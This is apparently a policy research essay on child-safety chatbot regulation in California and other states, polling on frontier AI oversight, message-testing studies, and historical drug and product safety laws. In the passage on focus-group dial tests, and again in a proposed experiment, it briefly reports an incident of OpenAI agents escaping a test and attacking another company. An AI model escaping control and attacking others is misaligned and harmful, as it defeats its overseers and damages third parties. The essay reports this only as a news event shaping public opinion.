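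Both sides were fairly open about their motives. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said building trust was important "for the societal license to be able to operate", as quoted in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media cited polls showing overwhelming support for protecting children, and told reporters he would rather have the legislature pass something similar quickly because that would save the cost of a campaign.

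### The critics' objections

Other child-safety groups were angry that Steyer had negotiated without them. Two of them, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent lawmakers a letter arguing that the measure protected companies. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports their three main objections.

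They argued that the measure defined harm too narrowly. It limited important protections to "severe harms", which they read as excluding mental or emotional distress caused by a companion chatbot. A 14-year-old who became withdrawn and anxious after months with an AI boyfriend might not count as harmed. The measure separately forbade chatbots from simulating romance with children, so the company could still have broken the law, but the narrow definition would have made it easier to argue that the child had not been seriously harmed.

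They also said it would exempt AI companies from consumer protections already in California law. That would be more serious than the loss of a new right to sue, because families like the Raines could still have relied on ordinary product liability without the new right, but an exemption might have weakened claims they already had.

Their last objection was that the law would be hard to change. John Bennett of CITED said changing it later would need two-thirds of the legislature, even if new dangers appeared within a year or two. CalMatters and KQED call the measure a state constitutional amendment, but Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* calls it a change to ordinary state law. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, also objected to putting such detailed rules in the constitution.

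The two-thirds requirement would have made it hard for regulation to go much beyond the concession. Bennett also thought Steyer had bargained badly. Advocates usually propose a very strong initiative and then use it to get a good bill from the legislature, but Steyer had compromised with OpenAI before the legislature had made an offer.

### OpenAI's hidden coalition

The campaign then damaged its own credibility. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organizations to endorse policies much like those in the measure, but its emails and website didn't mention OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* and Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* both cite a San Francisco Standard report that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition and that the company was its only funder. OpenAI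 had publicly pledged $10 million to the ballot measure, but several partners said nobody had told them the company was behind the coalition.

At least two organizations withdrew their support. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" to the Standard. Josh Golin of the children's group Fairplay had refused to join after learning of OpenAI's role. The hidden funding made OpenAI's version of audits and age checks look more widely supported than it was, though it doesn't make those measures bad policy.

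Gizmodo also hints at a business motive, since Altman heads a company that offers age verification. The law California eventually passed relies on an age signal that parents set on a child's phone or computer, so it would do little for such a company.

In March 2026 a coalition of child-safety and technology groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative completely. One member, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), said that letting companies write the rules on harms they had caused would set a dangerous precedent. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the groups wrote, noting that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

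OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold, and it never reached voters. The Assembly committee reported in July that both supporters and opponents of Adam's Law seemed to prefer the normal legislative process. Legislators had an interest in that conclusion, including Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee. But the complaint about lock-in was a good reason to prefer the legislative process.

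### From ballot measure to Adam's Law

The failed measure still shaped the law. According to the Assembly committee, Adam's Law and a parallel Assembly bill set out to build on its framework and covered its main subjects: age assurance, risk assessments, limits on content, privacy, audits and enforcement. Legislators then restored what OpenAI had negotiated away. Families can sue over failures in crisis referrals, parental notices, default settings and safeguards against harmful responses, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

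The bill passed on August 31, 2026, by 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Adam Raine's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward".

OpenAI endorsed California's bill on youth AI safety less than a year after its lobbyists had fought AB 1064. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026), O'Leary, the company's head of global policy, connected the endorsement to OpenAI's existing products. On August 18 the company had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies automatically if a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that the user is under 18. OpenAI had therefore already built much of what the law would require.

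Most of the industry took longer to accept the bill, if it ever did. In July the California Chamber of Commerce led a group of trade associations that opposed the bill unless legislators made it less burdensome. TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, objected to the bill's overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said it would hurt startups most. A rule that matches OpenAI's product costs OpenAI less than it costs a small competitor, which helps explain why the company broke with its allies.

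OpenAI may also have won changes in return. Legislators amended the bill on August 28, partly to narrow the cases in which families could sue, and OpenAI's letter of support to Newsom is dated the same day. Politico reported that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* adds that Altman's role in the amendments is unclear and that a person familiar with the matter denied the two had spoken.

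The rules on memory also changed. The June version would have required a chatbot to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. The final law limits memory, but O'Leary praised legislators for trying to preserve responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature. OpenAI argues that memory helps the chatbot detect worrying patterns. That is plausible, but memory also helps a chatbot act like a friend, which is what worries the parents.

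### Google's part in state bills

In September 2026, McQue reported for NPR that Google was helping to draft chatbot laws around the country. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had found in March that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely resembled a new Oregon law but were easier on companies.

Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. The exemption could cover Meta AI when a teenager uses it inside Instagram, and perhaps some of Google's chatbots. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the strictest left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

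The other difference was when a company had to treat someone as a child. Arizona's bill applied its rules for minors only to "an account holder who is a minor". If a 13-year-old without an account asked a chatbot for help with seventh-grade homework, the company would owe her none of the extra protections, even though it might easily guess her age. The trade group Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, replied that stricter wording could force companies to verify ages and collect more data about everyone.

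Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The six bills' similar wording suggests coordination, but it doesn't show that Google wrote them all. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he hadn't seen a model bill and that Google was simply consistent about what it wanted.

Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was pushing for a different bill in Hawaii, feared a law that would let "legislators feel like they did their job" while leaving minors unprotected. Leicht predicted something similar, except that the false reassurance would come from a product feature instead of a law.

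Colorado shows how much legislators can still change such a bill. State Senator Kyle Mullica, whose constituent Cynthia Montoya had lost her daughter Juliana, added a rule requiring chatbots to shut down sexually explicit conversations. The Senate passed the bill 24 to 11, the Miami Herald reported, but Montoya still opposed it. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 29. The exemptions remained important, judging by the title of Fox and Shah (2026), *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*.

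Advocates have written their own alternative, EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*. It is meant to protect users of all ages and treats chatbots as products whose makers are liable for injuries, much as carmakers are for faulty airbags.

### Which reading fits the record

Most of the states with companion-chatbot laws enacted them after the companies' changes of autumn 2025, which is evidence against the idea that concessions relieved the pressure for regulation. In April 2026, bereaved parents wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees to ask for strict rules, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). That month Bauer-Kahan said of chatbot platforms that "not a single one has been held accountable" (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2026).

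The clearest sign that concessions relieve the pressure for regulation would be a legislator dropping a bill because companies had already acted. The Assembly committee's analysis of Adam's Law listed new safeguards at six companies, including Snap, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, but the bill still went ahead. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 six weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, but he objected that the bill was too broad, not that companies had made it unnecessary.

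California fits the view that companies' voluntary concessions become a floor for regulation. Its law requires features that companies had already introduced voluntarily and also provides for audits and lawsuits. OpenAI went from opposing such a law to supporting one. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reports that the CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress, would likewise make parental controls mandatory. Schatz, one of the bill's sponsors, had received assurances from Meta the summer before and evidently found them insufficient.

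But companies' concessions can also become the most that a law requires. The CHATBOT Act does little more than require what large companies already offer, and the bills that Google supported limited who could enforce them. The outcome may depend on who takes part in writing the law. California had well-organized child-safety groups, a committee chair who had spent two years on the subject, and legislators who didn't need OpenAI's text. Smaller states have fewer staff and may welcome a finished draft from a company.

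Concessions may also have weakened the laws without stopping them. Adam's Law contains no general ban on companion chatbots for children, although some of its supporters wanted one. If OpenAI hadn't been able to present ChatGPT for Teens as a safe alternative, legislators might have gone further. But Newsom had already refused anything resembling a ban, so his position seems a more likely reason for the omission than OpenAI's product.

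### Did any concession touch frontier safety?

The three main concessions, which are parental controls, age estimates and limits on AI characters, did not relieve the pressure for regulation. They change who can talk to a chatbot and about what, but give no information about how a company tests a model for dangerous abilities or protects its weights. The terms of OpenAI's restructuring did cover frontier safety, but two attorneys general obtained them in a negotiation over charity law.

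Of the concessions on minors, parental alerts work most like a safeguard against catastrophic misuse. Software flags a conversation, and the company may then have to warn someone outside it. A developer needs a similar process if a user seems to be planning an attack. According to the Assembly committee, OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but did not tell the police. Eight months later, in February 2026, that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An alert to a parent might help in a case like this, but only if the attacker is a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon will rarely be one.

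OpenAI's support for liability over harm to children has not extended to catastrophes. In August 2026 it supported a law that lets families sue over harm to children. In April it had supported a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The company's witness warned of inconsistent state requirements and asked for a federal framework. OpenAI doesn't oppose all frontier rules, since it also backed Illinois's frontier law.

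Google separates the subjects even more clearly. In July it proposed an industry-based regulator for frontier AI, supervised by a federal agency and modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Existing law would cover less capable, widely used systems. Google's president of global affairs explained the plan in Frazier and Walker (2026), *Scaling Laws*. For minors, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* recommends federal rules, such as requiring statements that chatbots aren't sentient, banning gamelike rewards and requiring a set response to questions about self-harm.

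Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this division lets Google influence which harms get special attention. Frontier advocates might like the division because it would give catastrophic risk its own regulator, but it would also keep that regulator away from the cases that have angered the public. If ChatGPT encouraged a child to commit suicide, the case would go to the courts and consumer agencies, and the frontier regulator would have no obvious reason to ask how OpenAI had tested the model.

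## Does concern for children raise support for wider AI regulation?

Anger about harm to children helps frontier oversight only if it makes more people want rules for frontier models, or want them more strongly. Advocates on all sides quote polls, but they often confuse three questions: how many people worry about children and AI, whether the same people favor frontier rules, and whether hearing about harm to children causes them to favor those rules. Polls can measure the first two, but the third requires an experiment that randomly assigns who hears about such harm. Otherwise, people who follow these stories may favor the rules because they already distrusted AI companies.

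### Who worries about children and AI

Concern for children is widespread and crosses party lines. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the 2025 fight over the moratorium, reports that 93% of voters and 95% of Republicans were concerned about children seeing highly sexualized AI-generated content.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. In June 2025, before the Raines sued OpenAI, 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% worried about their child forming a friendship with one.

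Parents also support specific rules. According to the National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026), 85% want the law to make chatbots alert parents when a child asks about doing something harmful or illegal, and 79% want minors to need permission before they use a chatbot. Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning parents gave almost the same answers.

Parents are not especially hostile to AI. YouGov found that 37% of parents with children under 18 think it is a good idea to ask AI tools for parenting advice, compared with 22% of all Americans. A parent who wants a chatbot to send alerts may otherwise be happy with the technology and have no opinion about frontier models.

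### What the 90% figures measure

The best-known poll finding in this debate is that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector. Transformer reported it in roughly those words, as did the pollsters in an opinion piece for the Deseret News (2025).

In the survey reported in *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov asked 2,000 voting-age Americans which should be the higher priority for Congress: guardrails to protect children from harms "such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide", or "preventing states from passing their own AI laws" that could burden companies and slow growth.

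Someone who cared strongly about growth but thought states should make their own laws would have had to choose the guardrails. The question also named three frightening harms on one side and none on the other. Only two of the 2,000 people answered "I don't know", so the 90% must include many who had never thought about the subject. The institute opposes blocking state laws, and its question suited that position. These problems don't make the result false, but it reflects opposition to blocking state laws as well as concern for children.

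The other 90% figure comes from Utah. According to the launch announcement for House Bill 286, published by Utah Policy, 90% of the state's voters supported the bill. The announcement describes the survey as asking about requiring AI developers to have safety protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". Pollsters call such a question double-barreled, because a voter who cares only about chatbots or only about biological weapons can say yes. The survey was apparently the one commissioned by Encode and the Secure AI Project, which lobbied for the bill. They could have learned much more by asking half the sample about critical risks and the other half about children.

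Poll questions about preemption have a similar weakness. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a finding that 81% of likely voters don't want Congress to ban state laws "when it comes to protecting kids' safety and privacy online". The FRONTIER Act would leave those laws alone and override state laws on catastrophic risk, so the finding is little evidence of whether voters would object to the Act.

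### Frontier rules are popular without children

Frontier AI rules are about as popular in polls that don't mention children as in polls that do, which suggests that concern for children isn't what makes AI regulation popular. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults about rules for the most powerful systems. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* describes a poll of 1,000 people in May, when the White House was considering reviewing new models before release. Fox News also asked voters that month whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first.

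| Poll | What people were asked to choose or judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, September 2025 | Guardrails for children, or blocking state AI laws | 90% chose guardrails |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Protecting children online, or avoiding regulation for the sake of growth | 86% to 7% |
| Utah Policy, January 2026 | Safety protocols for critical risks and children | 90% in favor |
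| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest, or promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | White House vetting of AI systems before release | 82% to 4% |
| Verasight, July 2026 | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% in favor |
| Verasight, July 2026 | Federal power to block a risky system | 80% in favor |

Common Sense Media and Fox News asked the most similar poll questions. Common Sense Media's question mentioned children, and 7% sided with growth, compared with 19% who sided with innovation in the Fox News poll, which didn't mention them. Mentioning children may therefore win over some people who would otherwise resist regulation, but the polls also differed in date and wording, so the gap could have other causes.

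Other details of wording can matter as much. In the May poll by the Institute for Family Studies, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters backed vetting when the question presented it as a White House proposal. A separate question about safety tests did not mention the White House, and the two groups supported the tests equally.

That poll also gives the best evidence on whether the same people support both kinds of rules. It found that 88% of voters want AI systems tested for national security and 87% want them tested for their effect on children and families. At least 75% of voters must therefore want both (88 + 87 − 100), so no large bloc wants tests for children but rejects tests for national security. However, "national security" is a broad phrase, and some voters may have been thinking of Chinese spies rather than loss of control.

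In Britain, a power close to frontier oversight won support by a wider margin than restrictions on children's use of AI. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* asked 2,911 people to choose between pairs of statements. Letting the government investigate, audit and even halt risky AI systems led trusting companies to manage safety voluntarily by 57 percentage points. Tighter restrictions or bans on children's use of AI tools led by 39 points, though against an appealing alternative that described children using AI for learning and creativity. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public accepts frontier rules only when they come with protection for children.

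These numbers leave child-safety campaigns little room to raise support. If 89% of people already want independent review, a campaign could add at most 11 points. Campaigns have more room to raise the priority people give the issue. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, people who name important problems without prompting rank the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Legislators can safely ignore a rule with nearly universal support if hardly anyone bases their vote on it.

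Greater worry about AI doesn't always come with greater urgency about regulating it. Nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall, according to a 2026 Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor. Yet in a Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 said regulating AI is urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Some people may doubt that regulation would work. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans doubted the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026*.

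### Children against extinction

When people have to choose between messages, those about children clearly beat those about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find out what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

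Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied the least, so the exact wording seems to have mattered less. Even among people without children, they came second. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. But when they gave examples of the worst that could happen, they brought up the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

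Catastrophic risks include weapons of mass destruction as well as extinction. Messages about these weapons ranked in the middle and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaign for frontier AI oversight could use such messages without mentioning children or extinction.

The method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all are persuasive. It also doesn't measure whether a message about children makes anyone more likely to support audits of frontier models. A person could find the message about children the most compelling of the 18 and respond by asking for an age limit rather than audits.

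Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, planned experiments with eight conditions in both Britain and the United States. Its British trial randomly assigned people to read about different harms. Extinction scored 14 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 38 for damage to relationships and 100 for environmental harms. But the trial had no separate condition on children and chatbots.

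Trippenbach and colleagues offer one hint of a causal effect. Google searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero for years, then rose in late August 2025 as stories about AI and suicide spread. But 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies that same week, and people may have been searching for rules on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile. They also call the step from everyday harms to catastrophic risk "contingent" and write that it could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans.

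### The best experiments tested the reverse

The most careful experiments on competing AI risks tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run in 2024 with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. The participants came from the United States and, in the second experiment, Britain. Some read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk. Others read about immediate risks or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

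The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms as 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but this drop did not recur in the larger third experiment.

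Child-safety campaigns raise the reverse question of how headlines about immediate risks affect readers, but the published article reports only the effects of the existential headlines. The public data may contain the answer. A researcher could compare the group that read about immediate risks with the control group, and use the second experiment to test whether those headlines changed support for AI policies.

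Even that test would be imperfect, because the paper's examples of immediate harm include biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and a story about a teenager's death may affect people differently. It also wouldn't show how legislatures respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the experiments leave open how institutions divide their attention and money. Committees have limited time for markups before the August recess, so it is harder for them to act on two issues than for a voter to worry about both.

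### Starting with children and moving to catastrophe

Some campaigners hope to lead people from child safety to catastrophic AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with current problems, including harm to children, then turned to catastrophic risks and ended with six policies, among them federal tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch".

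In the first round, opening the script with current problems wasn't enough. The script also cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's escaped agents and the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them.

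This suggests that concern about present harms doesn't by itself lead to concern about catastrophic risk, and that a frontier incident does more to raise it. But the groups had no control condition, and the script changed in other ways between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing.

Participants in the first round supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which may be the more useful finding for advocates. It weakens the argument that people who become concerned about AI because of present harms will back the wrong laws. A campaign may also be able to win support for testing and incident reports without changing anyone's mind about extinction.

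Diffusion found a similar pattern in Britain, though it tested no message about child safety. Of five messages, one about runaway long-term risks drew the weakest first reactions, but listeners rated it higher after thinking about it. A message proposing an independent regulator with powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems did better, and the groups that had been most skeptical ended up almost as favorable as the rest.

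Real campaigns have produced even less evidence. Groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for a Better Future choose where to advertise, so support in those places may already have been higher. No public study seems to compare voters who saw child-safety advertisements about AI with similar voters who didn't.

### An experiment that would answer the question

No published study appears to test directly whether concern for children raises support for frontier oversight. One that did could randomly assign American adults to read one of four short news reports:

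- a report that has nothing to do with AI;
- a report on a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot;
- a report on AI agents that escaped from a test and attacked another company;
- the report on the teenager, followed by a paragraph explaining that the same company also decides how to test its models for help with weapons.

Everyone would then answer the same questions about rules for frontier AI, none of which would mention children. Comparing answers from people who read only the teenager's story with answers from those who read the unrelated report would show whether concern for children raises support for these rules without anyone linking the two. Answers from people who read the version with the added paragraph would show whether advocates have to make the connection themselves, as Trippenbach and colleagues believe.

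Since support is already so high, the questions should also force a choice. Participants could divide ten hours of a legislature's time among chatbots, frontier models and other subjects. If the teenager's story added two hours for chatbots and one of them came from frontier models, that would be displacement, even if support for frontier rules stayed at 89%. Researchers could invite participants to send a real message to their legislator. They could also repeat the questions two weeks later, because the effects of a single article often fade.

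The experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 89% to 92%. That is a fairly large sample, but well below the 10,800 people that Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

A second experiment could test Leicht's prediction that a narrow law uses up the pressure for a wider one. The participants, all California residents, would read about a teenager's death, and a randomly chosen half would also read a short, accurate account of Adam's Law. If Leicht is right, those who learn that the state has acted should allocate less of the legislature's time to frontier AI than those who don't.

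Campaigns could run a similar experiment outside a survey. A group planning to advertise on child safety could pick half of its target zip codes at random, run the ads only there, and then poll residents of both halves about rules for frontier AI.

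## When child deaths led to broad regulation of drugs and products, and when they did not

Since at least 1902, Congress has passed safety laws after children died. Some of these laws gave a federal agency power over a whole class of products, such as drugs, while one dealt only with refrigerator doors. A chatbot scandal would help oversight of frontier AI far more if it led to a law like those for drugs than if it led to a narrow product fix.

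*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, calls a common explanation of such laws the "tragedy narrative". In this account, a dramatic event shows people what an unregulated market can do, and their outcry makes politicians act. A rival explanation, capture theory, holds that industries get the regulation they want. Both explanations partly fit the law that began federal licensing of vaccines.

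### A license that vaccine makers wanted

In 1901 a five-year-old girl in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave her diphtheria antitoxin made from horse blood. Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*, recounts that investigators traced the serum to a horse that had caught tetanus. Two officials had let some of the contaminated serum go out anyway, and twelve more children died. Soon afterward, nine children in New Jersey died after smallpox vaccinations. Junod blames contaminated vaccine, though the local health board blamed infected wounds.

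Congress had no bill waiting, but it acted quickly. Senator John Spooner introduced the Biologics Control Act in April 1902, Congress passed it without hearings or floor debate, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on July 1. The act required companies that sold vaccines, antitoxins and similar products across state lines to get a federal license every year and print an expiration date on the label. The drafters took their list of products from French and Italian laws.

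Junod credits a local medical society with proposing the law and says Congress did not consult the Public Health Service, which had to enforce it. But circumstantial evidence suggests that the large manufacturers wanted the law and that the service quietly helped them get it. After the deaths, parents in Chicago refused antitoxin for their children, and diphtheria deaths there rose by a third in a month. States and cities were also considering making more of these medicines themselves, which could have put the companies out of business. A few weeks after the law passed, the drug company Parke-Davis told the service that no rules could be too strict for it. The Senate leaders who rushed this bill through delayed a general food and drug law, which some industries opposed, until 1906.

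The law became broader in practice than its text. It set no standards for a product's strength and barely mentioned manufacturing. But the Public Health Service had made antitoxin in its own laboratory since 1895, so it had scientists who could fill these gaps. Over the following years, the Service developed standards for strength, rules for factories and a system for approving each batch.

### The label that said "elixir"

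In the fall of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a raspberry-flavored liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for safety. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that a few animal tests, or a look at the published research, would have revealed the danger. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* reports 105 deaths.

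It was legal to sell an untested medicine, even a deadly one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize this one only because the label said "elixir", which implied a solution in alcohol, but the product contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it. The agency put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. With help from state officials, doctors and newspapers, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

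The FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, called the charge "technical and trivial" and used the case to argue for a new drug law. Congress already had a bill, which Senator Royal Copeland of New York had introduced in June 1933 and which had been through several versions by 1937. Cavers, who helped draft it, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass. The fight was over how strong it would be. Cavers says the industries wanted a law too narrow to disrupt their business but good enough to satisfy the public. Leicht fears that age limits on chatbots would likewise satisfy the public without disrupting the industry.

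Cavers admits that none of the earlier versions would necessarily have prevented the deaths. The drafters' task was to revise the old law within its existing administrative framework, which had no general licensing system. Looking back, he thought that a more ambitious bill would have been politically impractical, and he doubted that the science was ready for licensing. After the deaths, Copeland wrote a separate bill to bar companies from selling a drug "not generally recognized as safe" until the government found that it was not unsafe. A House committee added a similar clause to the main bill, which became law on June 25, 1938.

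But the deaths did not save other parts of the bill. In January 1938, a few months after the poisonings, the House voted to leave control of food and drug advertising with the FTC, which had lobbied hard to keep it. Apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residue, won a new way to challenge the FDA's rules in court, although negotiators weakened that provision before the final vote. Copeland had already dropped a system of quality grades for food in 1934.

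The disaster's effect on the rest of the law is harder to judge. FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* lists what reformers had wanted, including food standards, factory inspections and rules for cosmetics and medical devices. Most of this passed, and Ballentine thinks the deaths sped this up. The deaths may therefore have helped pass rules on products unrelated to the medicine, such as lipstick. But those rules were already in the bill, and if Cavers is right, many of them would have passed eventually.

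### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

The 1938 clause later helped protect Americans from a very different harm. Thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug in Tegmark's example, caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. She could do so because the clause covered the safety of new drugs in general, whereas a ban on the solvent diethylene glycol would not have applied to thalidomide.

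Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee investigated high drug prices, monopolies and patents. His original bill would have forced drug companies to license their patents to competitors after three years. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, the bill lacked support in the Senate until the thalidomide disaster. Congress then passed a heavily revised version that kept few of the provisions on price competition.

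The revised law required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. Both houses passed the law unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October 1962.

Kefauver's subcommittee helped make thalidomide an American scandal. In July 1962, it leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which called her a "heroine" on its front page, according to Asterisk's review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010). *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* also reports that Kefauver alerted the press to revive his bill. Carpenter argues that catastrophes alone did not produce the laws of 1938 and 1962. In his account, the FDA and its allies in Congress shaped what the public learned about both disasters, and the FDA's competent handling of them convinced Congress that the agency deserved more power.

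Critics see the 1962 law as opportunism. Hooper and Henderson point out in the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (quoted in an Econlib piece of the same title) that thalidomide worked as intended but was unsafe, and that the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs. They also cite researchers who doubt that even the new rules would have kept thalidomide off the market, because the usual laboratory animals would not have revealed the damage.

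Before 1962, companies could give experimental drugs to doctors almost freely as long as they labeled them experimental, and about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way. The 1962 law let the FDA control such trials. The critics miss this change, though they are right that requiring proof of effectiveness addressed a different problem.

### Refrigerators, pill bottles and toys

In the 1950s, children playing in abandoned refrigerators suffocated because the latches opened only from the outside. The Refrigerator Safety Act of 1956 required new household refrigerators to open from the inside. Manufacturers replaced the latches with magnetic seals. The law did not cover refrigerators already in use or give anyone the power to regulate other household products.

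Young children were also poisoning themselves with aspirin and household chemicals. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 let the government require packaging that adults could open but most children under five could not. The act covered many products but allowed only this one remedy, and it expressly gave the government no power over what the products contained. An economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission later estimated that child-resistant packaging for prescription medicines alone had prevented about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992.

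These two laws were narrow because the hazards had simple causes. A law could require refrigerators to open from the inside without having an agency study each one before it was sold.

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 was broader. In 1967 Congress had set up a National Commission on Product Safety, which spent two years collecting evidence on products from glass doors to toys. It estimated that household products were involved in 30,000 deaths and 20 million injuries a year. It also criticized Congress for legislating one hazard at a time, and its final report in 1970 included a draft bill. The resulting law created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can set standards, ban products and order recalls. The new agency also took over the refrigerator and packaging laws. Its powers still had large gaps, because Congress left out guns and tobacco, and other agencies continued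 to regulate cars, food and drugs.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) was not a response to child deaths, but it is the best historical example of what Leicht fears. An FTC survey had found that most children's websites collected personal information. The FTC asked Congress for a law protecting children's privacy but wanted to give companies more time to regulate themselves on everyone else's. COPPA requires parental consent before a site collects data from a child under 13. Legislators dropped the original bill's protections for older teenagers.

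In 2000 the FTC decided that self-regulation had failed and asked for a general online privacy law. Congress had still not passed one when Senator Blackburn called for one in 2025. COPPA may have removed the most sympathetic victims, children, from the debate. But general privacy bills also failed because of disputes over whether to override state laws and whether to let individuals sue, so it is hard to say how much COPPA contributed. COPPA also gave companies a reason not to learn users' ages, because a general-audience site has duties under it only if the site actually knows that a user is under 13.

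The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 was partly broad and partly specific to children's products. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint, and children had died from a lead charm, loose magnets and a collapsing crib. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had about 400 employees by then, fewer than half as many as in 1980. Congress limited lead in children's products and required independent laboratories to test them, but these rules did not apply to products for adults.

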